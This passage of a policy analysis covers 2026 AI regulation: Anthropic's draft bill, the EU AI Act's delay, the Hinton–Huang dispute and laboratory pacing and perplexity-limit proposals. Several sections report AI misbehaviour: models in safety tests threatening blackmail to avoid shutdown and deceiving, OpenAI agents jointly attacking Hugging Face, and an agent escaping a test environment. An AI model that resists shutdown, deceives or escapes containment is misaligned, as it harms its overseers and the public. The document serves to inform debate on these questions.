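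Cimino defended the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion by correctly saying that it came directly from California law. But SB 53 uses those numbers to define the dangers that a company must address in its published plans, while Anthropic's draft uses them to define when the government may take a model off the market. A model likely to kill 40 people would fall below the threshold in both. In California, the company's published plan would be less complete, but under the draft, Commerce couldn't use its new power. Cimino pointed out that the company would still be liable for the deaths and that the government would keep its other powers. He also accepted that it was probably time to revisit the thresholds.

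His best argument was that the power to block a model needs safeguards against abuse. Anthropic had reason to fear such abuse. It was already fighting the Pentagon in court when the Trump administration sent it an export control directive that led it to take its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline for everyone. A company with that experience will naturally want a judge to decide whether a model can be blocked. Mowshowitz replied that mistakes with frontier AI may be irreversible, so the government should be able to block a model first and argue about it afterwards.

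Anthropic wanted a court to make the final decision because it feared government abuse, but that fear can't explain why the draft gave the judge a one-sided list of harms to consider. A judge can protect a company from a vindictive government and still weigh the danger to the public. Leaving out that danger may have been careless, but the omission matches the company's commercial interest.

### Regulatory capture

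Economists call it regulatory capture when companies shape the rules that bind them to suit themselves. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit. A large company can do this by supporting strict rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, or weak rules that head off stronger ones.

For years critics accused Anthropic of wanting rules that were too strict. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, wrote in October 2025 that it was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Vance had said more generally that restrictions on AI would "unfairly benefit incumbents". When Anthropic called for mandatory testing, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that the company was trying to lock in its dominance.

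Anthropic supported rules that would not apply to start-ups, which counts against this charge. It praised SB 53 for exempting start-ups and smaller companies. Its June proposals would have applied only to Anthropic itself, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and perhaps Meta, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

A company that has just outgrown the exemption can still be at a disadvantage. If two audits a year cost $10 million, they take 2 percent of the revenue of a developer that earns $500 million, but only 0.02 percent of the revenue of one that earns $50 billion. Anthropic also gains when the law requires rivals to do what it already does. In its endorsement of SB 53, the company warned that without such a law, laboratories might face growing pressure to cut back their own safety programmes. That is a good reason to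 support the law on both public and commercial grounds, so the fact that Anthropic benefits doesn't establish why it supported the law.

The October draft points to the opposite kind of capture, in which a company asks for rules that are too weak. Another sign of this came in 2024, when Anthropic persuaded California's legislators to limit the state's power to sue under SB 1047 before any harm had occurred. Disagreements with Anthropic also put the Senate bill by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar on hold, according to sources cited in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*. The company wanted more public disclosure of risks but objected to giving Commerce continuing power to obtain orders against a model. In all three cases, Anthropic accepted duties to disclose but resisted the government's power to stop it.

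Its public position has since become stricter. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would place outside evaluators inside the laboratories and limit the pace of development. Karpf (2026) had already objected to letting the industry regulate itself in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow.

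Anthropic's record in the states is harder to dismiss as self-serving. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reported that Anthropic backed a Massachusetts safety bill while OpenAI asked legislators to consider a requirement closer to Illinois's. Calvin's group, Encode, also supported the bill. But a strict state law burdens Anthropic much less if Congress later overrides it, as the federal draft that made Calvin so angry probably would have.

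## The European Union's delay of its AI rules

The AI industry mostly tried to prevent or override laws in the United States, but in Europe it faced one that had already passed. The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its requirements were to apply in stages over three years. On 27 July 2026, six days before many of them were due to apply, an amending law came into force and postponed the most demanding ones.

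### What the Act requires, and when

The Act's most detailed requirements apply to two groups of "high-risk" AI systems. The first group is systems for listed uses such as hiring, education, border control and policing. The second is AI that performs a safety function in a product EU safety law already covers, such as a lift or a medical device. The company that develops a high-risk system must assess its risks, check its training data for bias, document how it works and make sure people can oversee it. For most of the listed uses, the company itself certifies that it has done this.

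The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Their developers must document them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

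The law firm Osborne Clarke marked every change to the Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The main dates are:

| Part of the Act | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| First bans, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
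| Marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale, unchanged for new ones |
| High-risk systems for listed uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI systems that produce sexual images without consent, or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

### From a call for a pause to a proposal

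EU governments were discussing a delay before the best-known industry appeal for one. Out-Law News reported that Poland, which chaired the meetings of EU governments in the first half of 2025, drafted proposals that included a possible "stop the clock" law. MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025) reported that in June the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, said it was open to a pause if the tools companies needed to comply weren't ready.

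On 3 July, 46 executives asked the EU for a two-year pause in its rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025) listed Airbus, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and the French AI developer Mistral among their companies. The executives warned that complex rules endangered Europe's AI companies and other industries' ability to use AI. The Commission would not offer a general grace period at that stage, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission not opening door to generalised “grace period”*.

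Four months later, on 19 November, the European Commission proposed a delay for high-risk systems only. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) was part of a package to simplify EU digital law. CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* explained that companies would have six months to comply with the high-risk rules for the listed uses once the Commission decided that adequate standards or guidance existed. If that decision never came, the rules would still apply from December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for products.

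The proposal would also have loosened the Act's requirements. A company can decide that its system isn't high-risk even though its use is on the Act's high-risk list, but it must then register the system in a public database. The Commission wanted to drop the registration requirement, which would have left outsiders with no easy way to find out which companies had exempted themselves.

### What Parliament and the governments changed

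The floating date had little support, even among companies that wanted a delay. The German AI Association (2026) welcomed the package as a whole but objected that companies could not plan around a date that depended on a future Commission decision. The member states and the European Parliament chose fixed dates in March 2026. Parliament adopted its position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

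The talks stalled in April over which product-safety laws the Act should work alongside, Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reported. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, and the final text became *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

Lawmakers kept the public database entry for systems that companies themselves declare exempt, but shortened it. They added the two bans on sexual material, which the Commission had not proposed. They also weakened the duty to train staff who work with AI. Companies must now support their employees' knowledge of AI but do not have to guarantee any particular level. Lawmakers moved industrial machinery out of the Act's main high-risk rules, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery law by August 2028.

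Because of the delay, some products will never have to meet the high-risk requirements. The Act has always exempted high-risk systems that are on sale before the rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. A company that lawfully sells its first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same version for years without meeting the requirements. Under the original timetable, it would have had to launch the tool before August 2026 to avoid them. Software changes often, so many products will lose the exemption, but companies now have a reason to call their updates minor.

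### The missing standards

The Commission's main defence was that companies had nothing precise to comply with. The Act requires, for example, an appropriate level of accuracy, without saying what that means for a program that ranks job applicants. European standards bodies were supposed to turn such phrases into tests. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the law. Without one, it must design its own tests and hope the regulator accepts them.

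Most of these standards were late. The European Union's amending regulation also cites late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities to enforce the Act as reasons for the delay. The Commission was responsible for much of the guidance, and national governments were responsible for setting up the authorities, so public bodies had missed their own deadlines too.

Civil-society groups replied that industry was benefiting from a delay it had caused. In EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), 43 organisations and nine individual experts wrote that industry was mainly responsible for the late standards, because companies strongly influenced how they were written. They asked the Commission to enforce the Act and to present evidence before changing it.

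Their letter doesn't show that companies slowed the work on purpose. Standards committees decide by consensus, and nobody had written standards for this kind of law before. Small firms also asked the Commission, in the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Joint Letter*, to delay enforcing the high-risk rules because most standards would not be ready. These firms can rarely spare staff for standards committees, so they are unlikely to have made the standards late.

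But the groups were right that, under a floating start date, companies that help write the standards could gain time by working slowly. Fixed dates remove most of that incentive, since the rules will now apply in December 2027 whether or not the standards are ready. Companies could still ask for another delay if the standards are late, and such a request has already succeeded once.

### The money and the meetings

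The technology industry spends about €151 million a year on lobbying the EU, more than 50 percent more than four years earlier, according to Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, calculated the figure by adding up the budgets that companies declare. It covers all digital subjects, including privacy and competition law, so AI's share is unknown.

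*Tech giants top lobbying spending*, by Pisonero Hernández, gives a figure of €73 million for large technology companies in 2026, still more than the banks or the energy companies spent. The lower figure does not mean that spending fell, because it comes from LobbyControl's *The EU Corporate Lobby League 2026* (2026), which covers only the biggest lobbyists across all industries.

Marinescu (2025) reported in *Big Tech has allocated 151 million euros to undermine EU legislation* that large technology companies had 146 recorded meetings with the Commission and 232 with members of Parliament in the first half of 2025. That is about three every working day, and AI was the most common topic, according to MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025). The meetings are evidence of access, but they don't show whether anyone changed their mind.

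Nearly all of this effort went into persuading officials, whereas Hinton complained in Geneva about efforts to persuade the public. The closest European parallel comes from earlier fights over other digital laws. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch group that investigates multinational companies, describes public advertising campaigns and supposedly independent small-business groups. One such group, the Connected Commerce Council, sent members of Parliament voting recommendations on behalf of small firms. When journalists contacted the firms, most did not remember signing. Google had paid for the council's EU work, and the council told SOMO that it discloses the partnership on its website.

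The US government applied pressure as well. Vice President J.D. Vance attacked the EU's "excessive" regulation in a February 2025 speech in Paris, which the Senate Commerce Committee later quoted in support of a moratorium on state AI laws. SOMO reported that the Trump administration had called the EU's digital laws anti-American and threatened to retaliate. The EU depends on the American market, so fear of a trade dispute can sway officials who would ignore a lobbyist, even if they don't believe that regulation slows progress.

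### Competitiveness, simplification and legal certainty

Lobbyists in Brussels often made arguments close to the claim that regulation slows progress. Meta asked the Commission to pause the Act so that the EU would not risk "falling behind in the global AI race". The quotation comes from Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026), which compares lobby papers with the Commission's proposals. DigitalEurope, a trade association that includes the largest American technology companies, had warned that the EU could fall further behind the United States and China.

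American opponents of regulation cited Europe as a warning of what rules could do to the industry, while those in Europe cited the threat of American competition. Opponents can make this kind of argument almost anywhere, since every government has a rival that might move faster. If two governments keep relaxing their rules in response to each other, both can end up with weaker rules than either wanted.

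The European Commission described its aims more mildly, as competitiveness, lighter burdens and high standards. "Simplification is not deregulation", an official said on the day of the proposal, according to IENE's *EU to Delay 'High Risk' AI Rules Until 2027* (2025). That is fair for some of the changes. One lets a testing body that already checks medical devices apply once for approval under both laws, which saves paperwork and protects patients just as well. But a 16-month postponement doesn't simplify anything, and it leaves people without the rules' protection during that time.

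Different parties used "legal certainty" to support different positions. Parliament used it to justify fixed dates, while EDRi used it in a letter opposing any reopening of the Act. *Strengthening the EU AI Framework for Innovation and Clarity*, a paper filed in the German parliament's lobby register in spring 2026, used it to justify pausing the entire Act until at least August 2028. Knowing the date helps companies plan, but that doesn't justify choosing a later date over an earlier one.

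Both sides were also arguing about effects that no one had observed. The Commission projected that its simplification plans would save up to €5 billion by 2029. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank with funding from technology companies, had claimed that the Act would cost the economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20 percent, according to SOMO. The think tank's parent organisation denies that funding determines its conclusions. Researchers can't yet test either number because the high-risk rules have never applied, and the delay means they won't have good evidence on whether these rules slow innovation until at least 2028.

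### How much the lobbying explains

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl matched the Commission's proposals to industry requests one by one. The comparison is more informative when it includes the final law and the requests that failed:

| Request | Who made it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year pause for high-risk systems and general-purpose models | European executives | 12 to 16 months for high-risk systems, none for general-purpose models |
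| Start of the high-risk rules at least 12 months after standards are ready | DigitalEurope | Fixed dates |
| Pause of the entire Act until August 2028 | Paper in the German lobby register | Rejected |
| No compulsory registration of AI systems | DigitalEurope | Shorter entries for self-exempted systems |
| Use of sensitive personal data to detect bias in all AI systems | Google | Granted, under strict conditions |
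| No ban on image generators that have effective safeguards against sexual images | Paper in the German lobby register | Granted in similar form |

Industry got part of what it wanted, but that doesn't prove its requests shaped the law. Parliament had written a version of the last item before it was endorsed in the lobby paper. Frontier developers, who had the most to gain from a pause for general-purpose models, didn't get one.

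Governments also had their own reasons to want a delay. A country that hasn't set up an authority to enforce the rules benefits from a later start even if no company asks for one. The executives who signed the July letter ran large European employers, and politicians would probably have heard their views even if the companies had spent nothing on lobbying.

Still, governments' wishes aren't independent of lobbying, because companies lobby national governments too, and ministers may then repeat the companies' arguments in Brussels. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found that Google had sent the German government proposals to weaken data protection law, and that a trade association had written to the Danish government about using sensitive data for AI.

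Some delay to the high-risk rules was probably coming anyway, because standards and authorities were missing. Lobbying more plausibly explains the changes that late standards can't justify, such as the attempt to abolish registration and the new treatment of machinery. The machinery change probably owes more to European manufacturers than to American technology companies. The wider permission to use sensitive data is harder to judge, because a developer often needs data on ethnicity to find out whether a system discriminates by ethnicity.

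### The powers that arrived on time

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. ComplexDiscovery had noted in June that the amendments left this date in place. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk or take the model off the European market, and can fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times New York's maximum for a first violation. Unlike the US government under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commission doesn't need to persuade a court first, though the developer can appeal to one.

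The amending regulation even added to the AI Office's authority. The Office is now the main supervisor of products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect those companies' European premises and impose daily penalties on any that refuse to cooperate.

These powers matter for the hope Hinton described to the Canadian Senate, that rules in Europe and Canada would lead American companies to comply everywhere. Spillover from EU law is called the "Brussels effect". Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl say Politico declared it over when the Commission proposed the omnibus. But the EU postponed the rules that were least likely to spread. A company can check its hiring software for bias in Germany and sell an unchecked version in Ohio. Testing a general-purpose model for Europe alone is much harder,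 because the developer trains one model for the whole world and has little reason to leave American users exposed to a danger it has found.

A company can avoid the EU's rules by keeping a product out of the EU. In 2024 Meta told Axios that it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because of what it called an unpredictable regulatory environment. Companies are more likely to withhold single products than to leave Europe altogether, since leaving would lose them one of the world's richest markets. They can also try to weaken the details of the rules. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* reported that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl had accused companies of doing this to the voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply.

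The Commission's powers may not cover work inside a laboratory. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. If an AI agent broke out of an internal test and hacked another company, its developer could argue that the exemption covered the test. If the courts agreed, the Commission could act against a dangerous model only once a company sold it in Europe, even if the model had already escaped from a laboratory.

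## Hinton, Nvidia and the AI laboratories on slowing down

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down. Two days later Hinton told Australia's ABC radio that the warning was sensible. He said that most experts now expect AI more intelligent than people within a decade, and that nobody knows whether people can keep it under control. Wood reported that Hinton said it would be foolish to build such systems until someone solves that problem.

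In February he had told the Canadian senators, "I don't believe in slowing it down." His view of the pace had since changed, but his view of the danger hardly had. He said in Ottawa that people would be "toast" if researchers didn't find a solution in time, and he used the same word in November as EU leaders debated AI, according to *‘Godfather of AI’ warns humanity could be ‘toast’* (Burne, 2026).

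### Doubts about a kill switch

In the same week as the ABC interview, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to rush a bill through the Senate that would let the government shut down dangerous AI systems. Another Republican, Rand Paul, blocked it. Paul said Congress needed more facts first, and asked whether every search engine or drug-prescription tool would need a shutdown switch too. Hinton raised a different objection, telling CNN that a kill switch wouldn't work in the long run, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026).

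His ABC interview suggests why. He said models in safety tests had threatened to blackmail people who were going to turn them off, and had also learned to deceive. An AI system much more capable than its operators might talk them out of turning it off, or copy itself elsewhere first. Hinton thought the real task was to make sure such a system never wants to cause harm. If he is right, people can't count on stopping a superintelligent system after building it, which is a good reason to slow down beforehand.

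### Huang's attack

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. On a *New York Times* podcast in September, he said of Hinton, "All of his predictions have been wrong. Enough predictions." Hinton has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity in the coming decades at 10 to 20 percent. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* that Huang called that figure "not grounded on science".

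Hinton's record gives this attack some force. In 2016 he said hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. If hospitals had listened, they would now be short of radiologists. That forecast was about one task in a field he knew well, whereas his extinction estimate concerns systems nobody has built, so it can't be checked against past cases.

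Hinton concedes much of this. He told ABC that experts are guessing and that an honest estimate is well above 1 percent and well below 99. Slowing AI because of a guess also has real drawbacks. Amodei, who wants to slow down, wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Huang said in the same interview that a laboratory that doesn't have control of its AI should not ship it. A regulator could enforce that rule by looking at how a product behaves, without estimating the chance of extinction.

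Hinton replied in a *Guardian* interview published on 13 October. He said he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. He said "you wouldn't get on the bus" if someone told you it had a 10 percent chance of crashing.

Most people would also refuse to board the bus if the risk were 1 percent, so Hinton doesn't need an accurate number. Huang would have to show that the risk is tiny, not just that Hinton is guessing. But the comparison leaves out what the passengers gain from the trip. Someone with a fatal illness might accept a 10 percent risk if the bus were the only way to reach a hospital. The comparison also leaves out that a country that holds back on AI is still in danger if another country goes ahead.

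Huang was wrong to say "all". Hinton spent decades working on neural networks when most AI researchers had little faith in them, and Nvidia now makes its fortune from chips that run them. But Hinton's radiology prediction was too early, and by his own account he didn't foresee today's language models, so he is a poor guide to dates. That is little comfort to anyone worried about superintelligence, since it could also come sooner than he expects.

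In the *Guardian* interview, Constantin reported, Hinton recalled that AI agents going rogue and communicating with one another had seemed far-fetched only a few years ago. "And it's all happened," he said. In July a large group of OpenAI's agents had worked together to attack the AI platform Hugging Face. The attack supports those who had warned of such behaviour, but it did little economic damage and is weak evidence about extinction. Hinton also weakened his own defence by saying that "we only have a couple of years to adapt" to AI, because Huang will be able to check that prediction in a couple of years.

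### The containment letter

On the day the interview appeared, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, signed an open letter with about 400 other scientists. According to Constantin, they wanted a global organisation to write containment standards for models with hacking skills and to keep a record of failures. Containment means keeping a model from reaching computers it isn't supposed to use.

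Such standards would cover a danger that arises before a model goes on sale. The approval system Hinton proposed the same month would largely miss that danger. The standards would delay only laboratories that still had to build secure test systems.

The record of failures could also help with Huang's complaint about guesswork. If the body knew how many tests the laboratories ran and how many models escaped, it could calculate a failure rate and see whether the rate was falling. Without access to the laboratories, it would learn only about the failures that companies chose to report. A good record of small escapes would replace some of the guessing, but it wouldn't give the probability of a takeover.

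### Whether Hinton now wants a brake as well

Hinton's remarks about pace during 2026 don't fit together neatly:

| Date and place | What he said |
|---|---|
| February, Canadian Senate | "I don't believe in slowing it down" |
| April, Geneva | A car without a brake is in trouble on a hill, and one without a steering wheel is in worse trouble |
| By mid-June, podcast | It is "nonsense" that regulation would act as a brake |
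| July, US state legislators | Regulation makes progress happen "in the right direction" |
| September, ABC radio | Amodei's call to slow down is sensible, and it would be foolish to build superintelligence before anyone can control it |
| October, podcast | A complete halt is unrealistic |

In February Hinton was talking about AI in general, and he said nobody could slow it down because it had many good uses. In September his strongest words were about systems more intelligent than people. The remarks contradict each other if taken literally, but someone can want hospitals to adopt AI quickly and also want nobody to build a superintelligent system yet. Hinton may also have become less sure that a slowdown was impossible after the head of a leading laboratory asked for one.

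In practice the two are hard to separate, because the laboratories sell hospitals the same general-purpose models they sell everyone else. If Anthropic spent an extra year on its next model, doctors would also get it a year later.

Hinton now wants both a steering wheel and a brake, and his Geneva comparison allowed for both. He can still say that the industry is wrong to treat regulation as *only* a brake, but he can no longer call it nonsense that regulation would slow AI, at least for superintelligence, because slowing it is part of what he wants. His comparison with the oil companies fits this position better, since it allowed for a slowdown. The change also gives his opponents something to quote, because an advertisement accusing supporters of regulation of wanting to slow AI down would now be right about Hinton, the best known of them.

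### What Amodei meant by pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He did not ask them to stop training models, and he wrote that progress "will still seem fast".

He was persuaded partly because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building the next generation, a process called recursive self-improvement. The attack on Hugging Face also persuaded him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents, more capable but no better behaved, could take over computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is also a guess, and Huang could object to it as he did to Hinton's.

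Amodei's plan has three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each laboratory, with access similar to an employee's, and check whether it kept its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Amodei conceded that they would need the government's help, including waivers from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, including China. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and had begun working with such evaluators by November.

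In 2023 he had rejected a pause because he couldn't see what researchers would do with the time. Models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so studying them for these dangers was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he thought that even one or two extra years spent on that research could greatly reduce the risk. By his reasoning, a slowdown is worth little unless the laboratories use it for safety work.

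Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, prefers pacing to a pause, which he thinks could leave the world in a worse position when development resumed. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) describes pacing as choosing the speed of development, faster when security is good and slower when institutions can't cope. But Leicht also complained that nobody knows what pacing means in practice, so opponents can accuse supporters of wanting things they don't want, and supporters can promise benefits that would never arrive.

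Amodei narrowed the idea somewhat in his November outline for legislation. Its five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wrote that developers needed to "not only steer in the right direction, but also slow down enough", which is close to Hinton's position in September.

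Karpf accepted that Amodei was sincere but doubted that the evaluators would be independent. Amodei had compared them to supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that those supervisors have power because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and he argued that an evaluator earning a fifth as much would eventually apply for one. If AI investors matched the salary, the evaluator would depend on the people with the most to lose from a bad report. Karpf compared the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

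Amodei had asked governments to require embedded evaluators at the other frontier companies, so it isn't quite fair to call his plan self-regulation. The problem of pay would still remain under such a law unless the government paid the evaluators or charged every laboratory a fee to fund them.

### OpenAI's proposal

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. Before passing each limit, a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

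In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and said competition drives progress and prevents a concentration of power. But a laboratory that slows down alone falls behind its competitors. OpenAI said that pausing training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, came "at a real competitive cost". If every laboratory had to stop at the same limit, none would lose ground to the others by being careful.

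In their proposal, Altman and Brockman didn't suggest a first limit, name anyone to check compliance or propose a penalty for breaking the rules, but they wrote that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. In a short commentary on the post, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is fair if the post is read as a set of rules, though Altman and Brockman were offering a starting point for negotiations.

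### Measuring a model by how well it predicts text

The laboratories need a shared measure to set a common limit. Eight days earlier, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed one in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity is a score for how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability to every piece of text that could come next. The log-perplexity is the average of −log *p* over the whole text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A lower score is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the log-perplexity. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, the same as for a choice between four equally likely options.

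The scores of OpenAI's models appear to differ only slightly. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) gives log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and 0.91 for GPT-4. Recent models score below 0.8. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right answer rose from 37 percent to 40 percent and then to about 45 percent. Yet Pachocki said the most powerful abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity began to appear below 0.8.

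Laboratories would take the measurement after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge amount of text. They might agree, for example, that nobody will train a model that scores below 0.7 until researchers can reliably detect deception. A laboratory would test its new model on an agreed text and stop if the score was too low.

The scores have recently been falling much faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for the evaluation group METR. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. A laboratory would now reach a limit set 0.05 below the best current score in about four months, compared with more than two years at the old rate. The faster rate covers less than a year, and OpenAI measured it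 on text from its own code, so other laboratories may see a different trend.

### Kaplan's objections and the replies

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures and published Anthropic's own curve, but he thought a limit based on this score alone would have three drawbacks. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reported these drawbacks with his figures.

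The score doesn't measure what a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks such as coding and gets feedback. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining score, but they get 127 and 142.5 points respectively on Anthropic's internal scale of overall ability. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 137 points on that scale to o3's 149. A limit based on prediction would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

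Kaplan also thought that laboratories could cheat with almost no sacrifice, by changing the training in ways that worsened the score but not the model. A limit on pretraining would push them to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce a model that behaves in ways people didn't intend. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan proposed also tracking a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

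Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) with the same perplexity still improve about half as fast as the best open-weight models do overall. If the same is true of the leading laboratories, a perplexity limit on pretraining could at most halve the speed of progress, which would still be a large effect for a single rule. It would probably slow progress less than that, since laboratories would move staff and computers to reinforcement learning, as Kaplan expects.

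Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, defended the idea while agreeing with much of the criticism. As an extreme example of cheating, they said a laboratory could train a model never to use the letter Z. The model would give Z a probability of zero, so a single Z in the test text would make its perplexity infinite, although it might be as capable as any other model. Auditors would easily catch that trick but would need access to the training methods and data to catch subtler ones.

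Larsen and colleagues also worried about what they call an overhang. While the limit was in place, researchers would keep discovering better training methods that they weren't allowed to use. A rival could steal these methods, or a laboratory could apply several years' worth at once when the limit ended. Larsen and colleagues thought the limit would still be worth having unless the later rush did more harm than the extra time did good, and they wanted it to cover research on better training methods too. They supported it only if a reasonable third party judged compliance, and Pachocki had not named one.

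Pachocki had listed several of the problems himself, including the difficulty of comparing laboratories and the progress made after pretraining. The proposal has already made more information public. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, thanked OpenAI for its figures and added, "More than Anthropic did!" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Within two weeks of Pachocki's post, Anthropic had published its curve as well.

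### Whether the companies still fit Hinton's description

Hinton described an industry that tells the public any regulation will interfere with innovation. Amodei was asking for laws that would deliberately slow his own company, and Altman and Brockman wanted limits that would bind theirs. All three accepted that a limit could slow AI but thought it could still be worth having, much as Hinton did when he compared AI companies with oil companies. His description doesn't fit the two laboratories' public positions at the end of 2026, though Huang's position comes closer to it.

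Brockman's case is the most awkward. He and his wife were among the main donors to Leading the Future, whose leaders had warned of a "vast force" that wanted to slow down AI deployment. The regret he expressed to OpenAI's staff in June may explain why he stopped giving money, but not how the network's aims fit with the limits he proposed in November. OpenAI has done no more than distance itself from outside political groups.

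He may have changed his mind after the attack on Hugging Face and the September escape. But the two positions are also compatible, since someone can oppose state laws and still want the leading laboratories to agree on a limit to superintelligence, especially if they help to choose it. Altman, too, urged Congress in June not to require government approval before release, and five months later he proposed limits that the laboratories would agree among themselves.

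Hinton's suspicion still has some force here. A laboratory that helps choose the measure can favor one on which it has room to grow, and if it helps choose the limit, it can set it just beyond its next model. Kaplan's objection doesn't obviously fit that pattern. Anthropic has invested heavily in reinforcement learning, which a perplexity limit would not restrict, but he argued for measures that would cover it.

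The companies also have expertise that a regulator needs. Nobody outside OpenAI could have published its perplexity scores, and Kaplan could show what was wrong with the measure because his company had comparable data. A regulator who ignored them would probably choose worse limits. The regulator could use their evidence and still make the decision itself, much as American regulators did when they set exhaust standards that the carmakers opposed.

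Antitrust law may force the laboratories to go to Congress anyway, because they can't safely agree to hold back their models without the government's permission. Congress can demand inspections and penalties in return. Amodei's November outline is stricter than the draft bill Anthropic circulated in October, but he hasn't yet turned it into a bill.
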